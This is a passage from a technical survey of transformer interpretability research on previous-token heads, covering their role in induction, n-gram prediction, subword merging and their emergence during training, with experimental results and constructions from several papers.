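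With smeared keys, one-layer models did get better at predicting later tokens in a text, as deeper models normally do, and two-layer models did so earlier in training than usual. This is good evidence that one-layer models had lacked the necessary information about the previous token. It is weaker evidence that induction caused the whole improvement, because smeared keys let heads select tokens by what came before them for any purpose. Olsson and colleagues also warn against drawing strong conclusions about large models, where other mechanisms could contribute.

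Smeared keys mix the current and previous tokens in the same dimensions, so the induction head can't separate them. If a match adds 10 to the logit and σ(α) is 0.2, "ley" gains 8, but the first "urs" also gains 2 from matching itself. If σ(α) is 0.5, both gain 5. A previous-token head avoids this problem by writing its label to a separate subspace, where the induction head can read it without also reading the token's own identity.

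Short convolutions, which are common in models with linear attention, replace each entry of the key with a weighted sum of that entry over the last few tokens, often four. Each entry has its own trained weights. Smeared keys are the special case with two tokens and the same weights for every entry. Because separate weights let some entries carry the current token while others carry the previous one, an attention layer with short convolutions on its keys can contain an induction head without relying on an earlier layer.

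### How much the two-head account explains

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research described a replication in a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper. In two-layer models without feed-forward blocks, previous-token heads reliably formed in the first layer and induction heads in the second, often one of each. The Redwood team replaced a head's attention scores with an idealised version and compared the resulting loss with the loss after removing the head.

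Making the previous-token head attend only to the previous token recovered 99% of the difference. The idealised induction head, which attended to the first token of the text and to exact [A][B] … [A] matches, recovered about 65%. Including matches on two preceding tokens added another 10%.

The 99% means that the previous-token head's departures from offset 1 hardly mattered in these models, but it doesn't show that the induction head's keys depend only on that head. Two other tests examined that dependence by controlling what the induction heads receive.

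*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* examines a two-layer model with a previous-token head, L0H0, and two induction heads, L1H5 and L1H6. Path patching splits the model's computation into paths, then runs the paths included in a hypothesis on the original text and the others on unrelated text. If the hypothesis is right, the loss at each token should stay the same. An earlier test applied a related technique, causal scrubbing, to a model with the same design.

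On the simple account, the induction heads' keys depend only on the previous-token head, their queries only on the current token, and their values only on the attended token. The next table scores each of these claims separately, then all three together. A score of 0% means the result is no better than giving the induction heads unrelated text, and 100% means the simplification loses nothing.

| Hypothesis | Causal scrubbing | Path patching |
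|---|---|---|
| Keys depend only on the previous-token head | 79% | 53% |
| Queries depend only on the current token | 51% | 49% |
| Values depend only on the attended token | 90% | 64% |
| All three together | 35% | 28% |
| Wider account | 89% | 74% |

Path patching gives lower scores partly because it is stricter. It counts the change in loss at every token, whereas the causal-scrubbing test compared average losses, so increases on some tokens could cancel decreases on others. The causal-scrubbing test also covered only positions where induction was likely to help.

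In both tests, the weakest part of the simple account was the query, which doesn't involve the previous-token head. Several first-layer heads attend mostly to the current token, and so add a transformed copy of it to the residual stream. The induction heads seem to use these copies as well as the original. Including the copies in the account raised the path-patching score from 49% to 73% for queries and from 64% to 86% for values.

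A similar change raised the keys' score only from 53% to 56%. It included what every first-layer head copied from the previous token, but nothing from further back. The keys therefore seem to depend on earlier tokens too, which would let an induction head match more than one preceding token.

Some of the remaining gap is unrelated to induction, because L1H5 also attends to tokens that tend to recur whatever came before them. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* calls this "parroting", and including the paths needed for it raised the overall score from 55% to 74%. The wider causal-scrubbing account added the last three tokens and the first-layer heads that attend to copies of the current token. Its headline score was 89%, while the detailed results for two versions were 86% and 91%.

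Olsson and colleagues also ran more than 50,000 ablations of single heads. In small attention-only models, almost all of the improvement in prediction over the course of a text seemed to come from induction heads. But their main ablation method can't measure what previous-token heads contribute to induction, because it removes a head's output while keeping all later attention patterns fixed, and a previous-token head contributes by changing a later head's attention pattern.

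### Redirecting and removing heads in larger models

An experiment on GPT-2 small redirected the attention of L4H11, the model's sharpest previous-token head. The prompt led the model to repeat a series of words in which "turtle" came after "ninja". Without the intervention, when "ninja" appeared again, the model gave "turtle" a probability of 99%. The intervention sent the "ninja" label to "pirate" instead of "turtle" and doubled the head's output. The model then gave "pirate" a probability of 65% and "turtle" 26%.

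This is more specific evidence than an ablation would give, because many kinds of damage could stop a model from copying "turtle", but few would make it copy the exact word that received the label. However, the experiment used only one prompt, and the intervention had little effect without the doubling, probably because other previous-token heads were still labelling "turtle" correctly.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports ablations in three models with about 1 billion active parameters. The experiment removed every head whose selectivity for the previous token was at least 100. Each of the 2,000 test sequences contained a random pair of tokens, A and B, among random filler and ended with a second A. Accuracy is how often the model's top prediction was B.

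| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | After removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 8 | 4.05% | 0.00% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 9 | 1.00% | 0.00% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE | 8 | 4.80% | 0.30% | 1.30% |

All three models did poorly even before the ablation, though they scored far above chance, which is about 1 in 10,000. OLMo 1B gave only 20 correct answers out of 2,000, so its accuracy had little room to fall. The scores may be low because a single repeated token among 256 random ones is weak evidence that the next token will repeat as well.

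In OLMoE, removing the previous-token heads lowered accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, while removing random heads from the same layers lowered it by 3.5. Most of the drop could therefore come from the general damage of removing heads, rather than from losing previous-token heads in particular.

The clearest result is for Pythia 1B, where the number of correct answers fell from 81 to zero, while removing random heads slightly increased it. But the earlier test with several random sets showed that the effect of removing random heads varies widely in this model. The control figures in the table are also identical to those the paper gives for removing three or four induction heads, so they may not come from removing eight or nine heads. The results fit the idea that induction depends on previous-token heads, but they don't reliably show how much.

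### Using induction to locate a name

In GPT-2 small, induction heads also help to complete Wang and colleagues' sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", even though the token after the first "John" was "went". The previous-token heads L2H2 and L4H11 copy information about "John" to the position of "went". When "John" appears again, the induction heads L5H5 and L6H9 attend to "went".

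Here the induction heads' output indicates where the first "John" was, rather than predicting "went", which would not help. Later heads move this information to the end of the sentence, where it reduces attention to the first "John" and leaves more for "Mary". Duplicate-token heads, which attend directly from the second "John" to the first, provide the same information without needing a previous-token head.

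To test whether position was what mattered, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of both groups with their output on altered sentences. When the replacement indicated the wrong position, the model's preference for "Mary" fell at least 88% as much as it did when they altered the later heads directly. When the replacement came from a sentence with a different repeated name in the same positions, the effect was less than 8%. The experiment changed both groups at once, so it can't show how much of the position information depended on the previous-token heads.

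The evidence that L2H2 and L4H11 feed the induction heads' keys is more direct. Wang and colleagues' method excludes routes through other heads, so L2H2 must affect the keys directly, not only through L4H11. This may be why L4H11's output had to be doubled in the "pirate" experiment. Wang and colleagues also looked for heads that affected the induction heads' queries, as pointer arithmetic would require, but found no significant effect.

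Other models seem to solve the task differently. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, removed the previous-token heads from three models. Accuracy fell by 82 percentage points in Pythia 1B (from 90.4%), but rose by 6 points in OLMo 1B (from 87.8%) and by 26 points in OLMoE (from 58.6%).

The increase in OLMoE may have occurred because removing the heads made the model more likely to predict a name, rather than better at telling the two names apart. Even before the ablation, it ranked the right name above the wrong one in 99.6% of prompts, and nearly all of its errors came from ranking some other word above both names.

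On Xu's three other tasks, which included continuing series such as the days of the week, removing previous-token heads affected OLMoE more than removing any other group of heads tested. Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models build many abilities on these heads. OLMoE was the only such model in the study, so the pattern could also be specific to it.

### Copying whole words

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a second way of copying text in four models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters. The token induction heads described so far copy one token at a time, while concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word, even if it spans several tokens.

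Suppose a model is about to repeat "windowpane", which its tokeniser splits into "window", "p" and "ane". A token head attends to "window", the next token needed. A concept head attends to "ane", because models tend to store the meaning of a word at its last token.

Feucht and colleagues found concept heads by taking each head's output just before a repeated word and inserting it into a run on a text where the word hadn't appeared earlier. They checked whether the word's second token became more likely. A head that copied only the word's first token would have little effect on the second. The strongest concept heads were mostly different from the strongest token heads, although a few heads attended both to the next token and to the end of the next word.

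Feucht and colleagues also found different effects when they replaced the outputs of each type with averages. Without concept heads, models got worse at translating words and producing synonyms and antonyms, but could still copy nonsense. They could still translate without token heads, but failed to copy nonsense. Either type was enough to copy English words. With 32 token heads ablated, Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence instead of copying it exactly. The separation was less clear in Pythia 6.9B.

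Feucht and colleagues connect previous-token information only with the token route and do not test whether concept heads also need it. Concept heads might depend on it indirectly, because the final token of "windowpane", "ane", can represent the whole word only if earlier layers have moved information about "window" and "p" to its position. Previous-token heads are one way to move that information.

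Concept heads might also need information about preceding tokens to find the right word. Suppose "the windowpane" appeared earlier and the current token is another "the". A token head can find "window" because that position is marked as following "the". A concept head looking for "ane" can't use the same mark, because the token before "ane" is "p" and "the" is three places back. Previous-token heads in three successive layers could relay "the" to "ane", or a single head could copy it from the first token of the word.

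A concept head may not need this information if it can find the word another way. In the test that identified these heads, the repeated word was the only meaningful one among random tokens, so a head could have found it without using the tokens before it. The translation task used lists of ten words, so the head could have relied on the word's place in the list. Removing the previous-token heads and comparing the damage to translation and to nonsense copying would show whether both depend on those heads.

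## How do they serve n-gram prediction and the joining of word pieces?

An induction head uses the previous token to find a place in the text. A model can also use the previous token more directly, to predict the next token from the last few. An n-gram is a run of n tokens, and an n-gram model predicts the last token from the n − 1 before it. A transformer can get the probabilities from its weights, where training has stored them, or by counting which tokens followed the same n − 1 tokens earlier in the prompt.

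Stored statistics can disagree with counts from the current text about which token comes next. Suppose a tokeniser splits "Bursary" into "B", "urs" and "ary", and a story has a character called Bursley. After "B" and "urs", the stored statistics favour "ary", while the counts from the story favour "ley".

### A lookup table in the weights

Svete and Cotterell (2024), in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models*, prove that a transformer with one layer and n − 1 heads can reproduce any n-gram model exactly. Each head attends to a token at a fixed offset back from the current token, from 0 (the current token itself) to n − 2. Together, the heads read the n − 1 tokens before the one being predicted. For a trigram model (n = 3), the previous-token head is enough, because the residual stream already holds the current token.

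Here are two rows of a trigram table, with invented probabilities.

| Previous token | Current token | "ley" next | "ary" next | Anything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | urs | 90% | 1% | 9% |
| B | urs | 1% | 60% | 39% |

After the previous-token head has acted, the residual stream at "urs" holds "urs" in one subspace and "D" in another. A unit in the feed-forward block can detect this pair by computing

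max(0, [current token is "urs"] + [previous token is "D"] − 1)

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The unit outputs 1 for "D urs" and 0 for every other pair. Its output weights then add the logarithm of each probability to the score of the matching next token, which is −0.1 for "ley" and −4.6 for "ary". The final softmax turns these scores back into 90% and 1%.

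The feed-forward unit is needed because a purely positional head can only add to what is already there. Without the unit, a "D" one place back would raise the score of "ley" relative to "ary" by the same amount whatever the current token was.

Svete and Cotterell's construction stores a complete n-gram table by giving every possible history its own dimension. For trigrams over 50,000 tokens, that takes 2.5 billion dimensions, but GPT-2 small has only 3,072 units in each feed-forward block. A real model can therefore store only some of the table, or a compressed version of it.

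Svete and Cotterell also give constructions with a single head per layer. In one, each of n − 1 layers attends to the previous position and copies its contents forward, so information about earlier tokens moves one position per layer. Another uses only one layer with one head, which packs the identities and positions of the last n − 1 tokens into one vector. A feed-forward network with n − 1 layers then unpacks the vector. In this construction, the bits of precision needed per value grow in proportion to the length of the text.

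These are existence proofs, and Svete and Cotterell trained no models. The proofs assume hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest logit, or a sparse alternative to softmax that can produce exact zeros. Svete and Cotterell only conjecture that a close approximation is possible with ordinary softmax attention. Because several constructions can do the same task, they warn that where individual heads attend is not enough to determine whether a model has learned an n-gram model.

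Trained models don't look much like the version with one head per offset. In the 7 to 8 billion parameter models described earlier, heads that attend specifically to offset 2 were rare and fairly weak. A chain of previous-token heads, or a broad head that blends several recent tokens, fits those counts better.

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* gives some direct evidence of stored n-grams in a small two-layer model trained on text. It sorted the predictions that each head contributed to, and for six heads, almost all of the otherwise unclassified cases were n-grams. Head L0H0 specialised partly in set phrases such as "Chamber of Commerce" and "plenty of room". To predict "Commerce" after "of", the model needs information about the word before "of".

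The test was lenient, though. It counted the text from the most-attended token up to the predicted token as an n-gram if that text appeared in at least two different contexts. Any head that attends to nearby tokens will often produce short, common stretches of text. A head could also find "Chamber" by its content, without being positional.

### Counting within the prompt

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) studied counting separately from stored knowledge in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*. They trained small transformers on sequences that each came from a new Markov chain, a random process in which the current token alone determines the probabilities for the next. They mostly used two or three possible tokens and drew every set of transition probabilities uniformly at random. Since a model can't memorise the probabilities for a new chain, it can predict well only by estimating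 them from the sequence so far.

In the sequence 2 1 2 3 2 1 3 2, the current token is the final 2, and the earlier 2s were followed by 1, 3 and 1. A previous-token head marks those three positions as coming after a 2. A head in the next layer attends equally to the marked positions, so its output is two thirds "1" and one third "3". Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head. It is the induction circuit of the previous section with attention spread over every match, so its output reflects how often each token has followed a 2.

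The raw frequencies aren't quite the best prediction, because three observations don't prove that 2 never follows 2. Under a uniform prior, the best estimate that token j follows token i is

(cᵢⱼ + 1) / (Nᵢ + k)

where cᵢⱼ is the number of times j has followed i, Nᵢ is the number of times anything has followed i, and k is the number of possible tokens. For the example, this gives 1/2 for "1", 1/6 for "2" and 1/3 for "3".

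Edelman and colleagues prove that two attention-only layers with one head each can compute the raw frequencies. Their trained two-layer models came close to the loss of the best estimate. By the end of training, the models' attention matched the construction in the proof, with each token in the first layer attending to the token before it. One-layer models never reached this solution.

Such tasks leave out much of what makes language predictable. *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) points out that Edelman and colleagues assumed an unlimited supply of training data. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) points out that when the next token depends on several previous ones and each context's probabilities are drawn independently, observations after one context give no information about any other. In English, however, what follows "Mrs Durs" is good evidence about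 what follows "Mr Durs". That paper therefore also uses a prior that tends to give similar continuations to contexts with the same ending, so a model can gain from combining counts for short and long contexts.

### Matching longer contexts

In a Markov chain of order k, the next token depends on the last k tokens. Order 1 corresponds to bigrams and order 2 to trigrams. A model that counts at order 2 must find earlier places where the last two tokens occurred in the same sequence.

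Suppose a text contains "D urs ley" and "B urs ary", and now ends in "D urs". An ordinary induction head matches only "urs" and divides its attention between "ley" and "ary". To choose "ley", the later head must match the current "urs" with the token one place before "ley", and the preceding "D" with the token two places before "ley". The previous-token head therefore contributes to both the query and the key, whereas in basic induction it contributes only to the key.

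The direct way to build this uses k heads in the first layer, at offsets 1 to k. Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov Data*, prove that two attention-only layers are then enough for any order k. With T for the last position, the second layer's logit for position n is proportional to the number of matches:

Σⱼ [token n − j = token T − j + 1],  with j running from 1 to k

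A complete match has only one more matching token than a position that is one token short, so each matching token has to add a lot to the attention logit. If each adds 5, and there are 100 positions one token short and one complete match, the complete match gets about 60% of the total attention on those 101 positions.

Extra layers reduce the number of heads needed. In another of Rajaraman and colleagues' constructions, with one head per layer, the first head attends one place back, the second two places back and the third four places back. Each layer passes on everything the previous one collected, so the window doubles from two tokens to four to eight. The number of layers therefore grows only with the logarithm of k. The theorem gives the number of layers as log₂(k + 1), rounded up, but this seems to leave out the final layer that does the matching. For k = 6 the formula gives three layers,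 which the paper's own lower bound rules out, and adding one layer removes the conflict.

With feed-forward blocks and normalisation, the number of layers doesn't have to grow, because the attention weights can record token order. For example, a head could weight the last three tokens in the ratio 4:2:1, from oldest to newest. For the context A B A, the total is then 5 for A and 2 for B, and no other arrangement of three tokens gives the same totals. A later head can then compare contexts by comparing their totals.

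Normalisation is needed because a plain dot product can be higher for the wrong context. The blend for A B A is (5, 2). Its dot product with itself is 29, but its dot product with the blend for A A A, (7, 0), is 35. After normalisation scales both vectors to length 1, the correct context scores 1 and A A A scores 0.93.

Rajaraman and colleagues use this method to prove that three layers with one head each can handle any order. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) reduces this to two layers. Its first-layer head weights tokens by powers of three, so for order 3 it gives 8% of its attention to the previous token, 23% to the token two back and 69% to the token three back. The keys use this blend of the three tokens before each position. The query needs a blend of the current token and the two before it, which the feed-forward block can produce by subtracting the oldest token and adding the current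 one. It can identify the oldest token with a simple threshold because that token always has more than half of the weight.

The next table compares the constructions. In each of them, the last layer has one head.

| Layers | Heads in each earlier layer | Feed-forward blocks and normalisation | Highest order learned in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | k | no | 2, with three heads in each layer |
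| about log₂ k, plus one | 1 | no | – |
| 3 | 1 | yes | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | yes | – |
| 2 | 1 | yes | 4 |

The last column shows what researchers have trained successfully with a similar design. These values aren't limits, since 8 was the highest order that Rajaraman and colleagues tried, and the order 2 result comes from Edelman and colleagues' single trigram experiment. Edelman and colleagues also found that attention-only models with one head could do no better than bigrams. Rajaraman and colleagues trained for longer and used complete transformer layers, and either difference could explain why their single-head models did better.

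Successful training doesn't mean that a model found the construction in the proof. The best evidence that one did is an attention map in *What One Cannot, Two Can*, which shows a two-layer, single-head model trained on order 3 chains. The model attended to offsets 1, 2 and 3 with increasing strength and to nothing further back. Such a head would be easy to miss in a count of previous-token heads, because the 8% of its attention at offset 1 is below the 10% threshold that Cheng and colleagues used. It still supplies the previous token to the later parts of the model.

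Using fewer heads also makes it harder to tell an exact match from a near match. At order 3, changing the most recent token of A B A shifts the blend from (5, 2) to (4, 3), and the similarity falls from 1 to 0.966. A head must multiply that difference by about 145 to produce a logit margin of 5. At order 8, the same change to an alternating context lowers the similarity by only 0.000025, so the multiplier rises to about 200,000. With k separate heads, the margin for one changed token doesn't depend on k.

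Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bounds show how far attention-only models can economise. If the earlier layers' attention depends only on position, a model with L layers can't match contexts of order k when

(H₁ + 1)(H₂ + 1) … (H_L₋₁ + 1) ≤ k − 2

where H₁, H₂ and so on are the numbers of heads in those layers. Each layer can multiply the size of the window by at most its number of heads plus one. The assumption about position is reasonable for the order 1 model they examined, where the first layer attended to the previous token and hardly varied between sequences. At higher orders, the attention depended more on the tokens.

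They also prove, without that assumption, that a one-layer transformer's width or number of heads must grow almost in proportion to the length of the text. The bound is loose at practical sizes. For a model with GPT-2 small's width of 768 and 12 heads per layer, using 16-bit numbers, it rules out order 3 counting only for texts longer than about 38,000 tokens.

### Heads that match two tokens

Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Language Learning*, looked for these mechanisms in a task built on random automata rather than n-grams. Each automaton moves among 4 to 12 hidden states and emits a symbol at each move. Each problem in their benchmark, RegBench, contains 10 to 20 strings produced by one automaton. The model has to continue the strings, and a prediction is correct if the automaton could have produced that symbol next. The last few symbols often narrow down the hidden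 state but don't always determine it.

In an eight-layer transformer with one head per layer, the heads in layers 2 and 3 both attended to the previous token. Together they can relay information from two places back, as in Svete and Cotterell's construction with several layers. The head in layer 5, which Akyürek and colleagues call an n-gram head, attended to symbols that had followed earlier occurrences of the last two symbols. For example, when the text ended in "nh", it attended to whatever had come after each earlier "nh". It didn't appear to favour matches where the automaton had been in the same hidden state.

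The attention maps cover a short stretch of one sequence, so they show that such a head exists but not how much the model relies on it. Separate evidence comes from the models' predictions, which Akyürek and colleagues compared using total variation distance (0 for identical distributions, 1 for distributions with no overlap). Over the first 100 symbols, a 12-layer transformer's predictions were 0.21 from those of a trigram model that counts within the prompt, and 0.31 from those of a standard algorithm for inferring the automaton. The closest match, at 0.16, was a small network given only the frequencies of single symbols, bigrams and trigrams, which it learned to combine. A two-layer transformer's predictions were closer to those of a bigram model (0.20) than to those of a trigram model (0.25).

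Akyürek and colleagues then built n-gram heads by hand and inserted them into two linear-attention models, RetNet and GLA. These heads attend equally to every position that follows a match of one, two or three tokens. The table gives accuracy on RegBench after training on 2,500 problems.

| Model | No added heads | One-token matches | One and two tokens | One to three tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
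| RetNet | 80.0% | 81.4% | 92.5% | 94.0% |
| GLA | 52.6% | 81.9% | 92.9% | 94.6% |
| Transformer | 92.6% | – | – | – |

GLA and RetNet performed as well as the transformer once they could match two tokens. GLA made most of its gain from matching one token, as an ordinary induction head does, while RetNet improved mainly when it could match two.

Ready-made n-gram heads also helped with ordinary text. In language models with 340 million parameters, replacing two layers with n-gram heads and feed-forward blocks lowered perplexity from 16.96 to 15.82 for a transformer and from 16.55 to 15.86 for RetNet. GLA improved from 15.65 to 15.24, but only to 15.54 when all its added heads matched a single token, so longer matches are useful in real text. Because the researchers supplied the heads, the experiment can't show that language models develop them on their own. If anything, the size of the gains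 suggests that the unmodified models hadn't learned to match n-grams well.

There is less evidence about heads that form unaided in models trained on text. It comes mainly from the two-layer models in the previous section, whose induction heads showed signs of matching more than one preceding token.

### Joining the pieces of a word

When a tokeniser splits a word, no single embedding represents it. The early layers are thought to combine the pieces into one representation, a process called detokenisation. A previous-token head can supply the neighbouring piece, but it copies the previous token even when that token belongs to a different word. If a name ending in the pieces "urs" and "ley" is followed by "slept", the head copies "urs" at "ley" and then copies "ley" at "slept", across the word boundary.

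Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, describe subword merging heads, which attend only to earlier pieces of the same word. If "Dursley" is split into "D", "urs" and "ley", such a head attends from "ley" to "D" and "urs". A word that is a single token, such as "slept", has no earlier pieces. Unlike a previous-token head, a subword merging head must distinguish a token that continues a word from one that starts a new word. Tokenisers such as GPT-2's make this easier, because a token that starts a word usually includes the space before it.

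The evidence comes from Llama 2-7B, a pretrained model, on 1,000 sentences of web text. Both previous-token heads and subword merging heads turned out to be important in general. The measure of importance rests on the fact that the residual stream after each attention block is a sum of vectors, one for each head and attended token, plus the stream from before. If the vectors z₁, z₂ and so on add up to y, each one's importance is proportional to

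max(0, ‖y‖ − ‖y − zⱼ‖)

where ‖y‖ is the sum of the absolute values of y's entries. For z₁ = (3, 0) and z₂ = (0, 1), the sum is (3, 1), and the two vectors get 75% and 25% of the importance.

For each token, Ferrando and Voita listed the importance of every head and feed-forward block, then plotted these lists in two dimensions. Tokens that start a word were clearly separated from those that continue one. Numbers formed two clusters, one for first digits and one for later digits. The model therefore processes continuations differently from beginnings, as it would if it had heads specialised for subwords.

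A head is important here if it contributes a large share of the sum at one layer. It could write a large vector that later layers don't use, so this measure is weaker evidence than an ablation would be. *The Same But Different* (2024), which uses the same method to compare languages, also notes that the method tends to find larger circuits and more generic components than path patching does. This matters little for finding which heads are important in general, but it makes a particular head's function harder to identify.

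### Predicting it from the weights

Kamoda and colleagues' analysis of GPT-2's first layer explains how heads favour nearby tokens and also predicts which tokens those heads tend to join. The researchers isolated the part of the logit that depends only on the two tokens and calculated it for the whole vocabulary, without running the model on any text.

When the current token is "iens", the highest-scoring of the 50,257 possible tokens in L0H7 are " sap" and "Al", which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". In L0H4, the highest-scoring token for "tarian" is "Liber". L0H7 also matches tokens across word boundaries. Its top tokens for " Jackson" include "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael", and for " Korea" they are "North" and "South".

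To test this more widely, Kamoda and colleagues measured how well each head's scores separate tokens that often come before the current one in web text from those that don't. They used AUROC, which is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation. L0H7 had the highest average, at 0.88, followed by L0H11 at 0.81 and L0H6 at 0.79. Four of the 12 heads were below 0.5, including L0H1 at 0.40. L0H1 gives higher scores to tokens identical to the current one, so it does little to help join different pieces.

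L0H7 also favours nearby tokens regardless of what they are, so its attention depends on both position and content. Suppose, for illustration, that each step back lowers the attention logit by 0.5 and a matching piece raises it by 3. A matching piece two places back then gets about 12 times as much attention as an unrelated previous token. Ten places back, it gets only about a fifth as much as that previous token. The head can therefore attend to " sap" just before "iens" while mostly ignoring an "Al" from an earlier sentence.

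A third part of the logit in L0H7 is higher for rare tokens than for common ones, whatever the current token is. Its rank correlation with token frequency is −0.68. This preference should help the head ignore words such as "the", which are often nearby but rarely part of a split word.

The AUROC test covers all common pairs of tokens, including ordinary phrases, so it doesn't measure the joining of word pieces alone. The analysis also covers only where the heads attend. Kamoda and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explain how a model turns off attention to nearby tokens when the current token is already a complete word. L0H7's attention to "Michael" at " Jackson" suggests that this head, at least, doesn't strictly turn it off.

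Attention only brings the pieces to the same position, and another component must then detect the combination. Kamoda and colleagues cite earlier work that found feed-forward neurons responding to "Libertarian", which that model's tokeniser had split into "Libert" and "arian". Such a neuron could work like the "D urs" unit in the trigram example, responding only when both pieces are present. Storing a trigram would then differ from recognising a split word mainly in that it outputs a prediction of the next token rather than a representation of the whole word.

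## When and why do these heads form in training?

Predicting trigrams and performing induction both require information about the previous token, so training could produce previous-token heads for either purpose. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) examined Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE at eight to ten points in each model's training. In all three, heads first passed the selectivity thresholds for previous-token attention (100) and induction (50) early, within the first 0.3% to 2.1% of training.

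These percentages depend heavily on how many tokens each model saw in training. Pythia 1B's 2.1% is about 6 billion tokens out of 300 billion, while OLMo 1B's 0.3% is about 10 billion out of 3 trillion. Pythia has the highest percentage but needed the fewest tokens.

The dates are also upper limits, because the checkpoints are far apart. Xu's main series of Pythia checkpoints has none between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, so the previous-token heads could have formed at any point from 0.4% to 2.1% of training. A separate check at step 1,000, about 0.7% of training, already showed a head with an induction selectivity of 125. Trott found that strong previous-token attention appears after about 1,000 steps in smaller Pythia models, which suggests that the previous-token heads may have formed at around the same time. OLMoE already had both kinds of head at its earliest published checkpoint, after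 20 billion tokens.

Weaker previous-token attention can take longer to spread across heads. Xu also recorded when 30 heads in each model had a previous-token selectivity of at least 30. A head with a selectivity of 30 gives about 10% of its attention to the previous token if the other tokens share the rest equally. Pythia reached this threshold by 6 billion tokens and OLMoE by 20 billion, but OLMo only by 117 billion, or 3.8% of its training. The cause of OLMo's delay is unclear because the models differ in design and training data, and each was a single training run.

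A head that qualifies as a previous-token head early in training may not qualify later. In OLMoE, some heads lost their previous-token pattern during training while others gained one, although the two dense models showed little such change. Attention sinks developed mostly after the first previous-token heads. In OLMo, the share of heads that mainly attend to the first token rose from 7% at 117 billion training tokens to 70% at 264 billion. A head's previous-token score can therefore fall late in training as the head shifts some of its attention to a sink.

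### Do induction heads come first?

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* gives more detailed timing for the GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters, which has 89 checkpoints over 17,600 steps. It sorts heads by their behaviour at the end of training, then finds when each head's output first became varied enough to pass a threshold.

| Type of head | Heads | Average step | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 5 | 840 | 800–1,000 |
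| Current-token | 14 | 1,257 | 800–2,400 |
| Previous-token | 9 | 1,556 | 800–4,600 |

Induction heads could still depend on previous-token heads, even though the averages seem to contradict this. An induction head doesn't need all nine previous-token heads, and the earliest of them had passed the threshold by step 800, as early as any induction head. The latest, which passed at step 4,600, also raises the average considerably. The other eight average about step 1,175.

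The threshold also doesn't measure attention to offset 1. It uses the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions a head's output spans across 2,000 test sequences. If pₘ is the share of the output's total squared size that lies along direction m, the ratio is

exp(−Σₘ pₘ ln pₘ)

The ratio equals 1 if every output lies along the same direction, and reaches the threshold of 15 if the outputs spread evenly over 15 directions. A head that attended perfectly to the previous token but copied only whether it was plural would still have a low ratio. An untrained head can have a high ratio without attending to anything in particular. For example, Pythia's first-layer heads start at about 60.

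The ratio can also rise long before the attention pattern appears. Xu found that the ratio for Pythia 1B's main induction head reached 27 at 0.5 billion tokens, when the head gave the induction target less attention than it gave the average token. The head's induction selectivity was only 4 at 1.1 billion tokens, and passed 50 by 6.3 billion. The induction heads in the 124-million-parameter model may likewise have begun to perform induction later than step 840. These dates are compatible with previous-token heads forming first, but can't establish that order.

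The two-layer attention-only model in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* provides better evidence. It learned bigrams first, then n-grams and similar patterns with gaps. Previous-token heads developed next, followed by induction heads. Both kinds of head switched to these roles after first helping to predict simple n-grams.

### How gradient descent finds the previous token

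At the start of training, no head in a later layer can use information about the preceding token. A theory of how previous-token heads form therefore has to explain why gradient descent would start to build them.

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, studied how these heads form in training using sequences of 256 characters. Most characters follow bigram statistics taken from Shakespeare, which are the same in every sequence. The exceptions are the characters that come after a few trigger characters. Within a sequence, the same character always follows a given trigger, but that character changes from one sequence to the next. The model can store the Shakespeare statistics in its weights, but it needs induction to predict what follows a trigger.

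The model learned the fixed bigrams first, since they depend only on the current character. It then learned the induction circuit roughly from the output backwards:

1. The second layer's output matrix learned to turn a copied character into a prediction. This works even when attention is spread evenly, because the right answer has already appeared somewhere in the sequence.
2. The second layer learned to match the current trigger with traces of its earlier occurrence. With even attention in the first layer, every position after a trigger carries a faint trace of it.
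3. The first layer learned to attend to the previous token, which makes the trace strongest at the position right after the trigger.

To test the order in which the matrices are learned, Bietti and colleagues froze some of them for the first 300 steps. Training the attention matrices didn't help until the output matrix had learned its part. The second layer's matching was also easier to learn with the first layer frozen than the first layer's attention was with the second frozen, though training both together seemed to help.

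They also prove that one gradient step on each of these three matrices, in this order, is enough to produce the circuit. The theorem assumes unlimited data and imposes the order, so the experiments are better evidence for the order. The theorem and the experiments both use a simplified model with random, frozen embeddings and value matrices. The first layer's output matrix is also frozen, and each query matrix is fixed at the identity.

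Because the frozen position vectors are random, learning to attend from position 8 to position 7 doesn't help the previous-token head attend from 9 to 8. The model learned the first 64 positions much faster than later ones, probably because it only needs to find a trigger's first appearance, which is usually early in the sequence. GPT-2's helix and rotary encoding let one rule cover every position, so models that use them may not show this delay.

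*How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2024) explains why the head would attend to the previous token rather than any other. In the paper's task, each token depends on at most one earlier token, called its parent. The pattern of parents is the same in every sequence, but the transition probabilities vary between sequences. If every token's parent is the one before it, the sequence is a Markov chain and the task is the in-context bigram counting described earlier.

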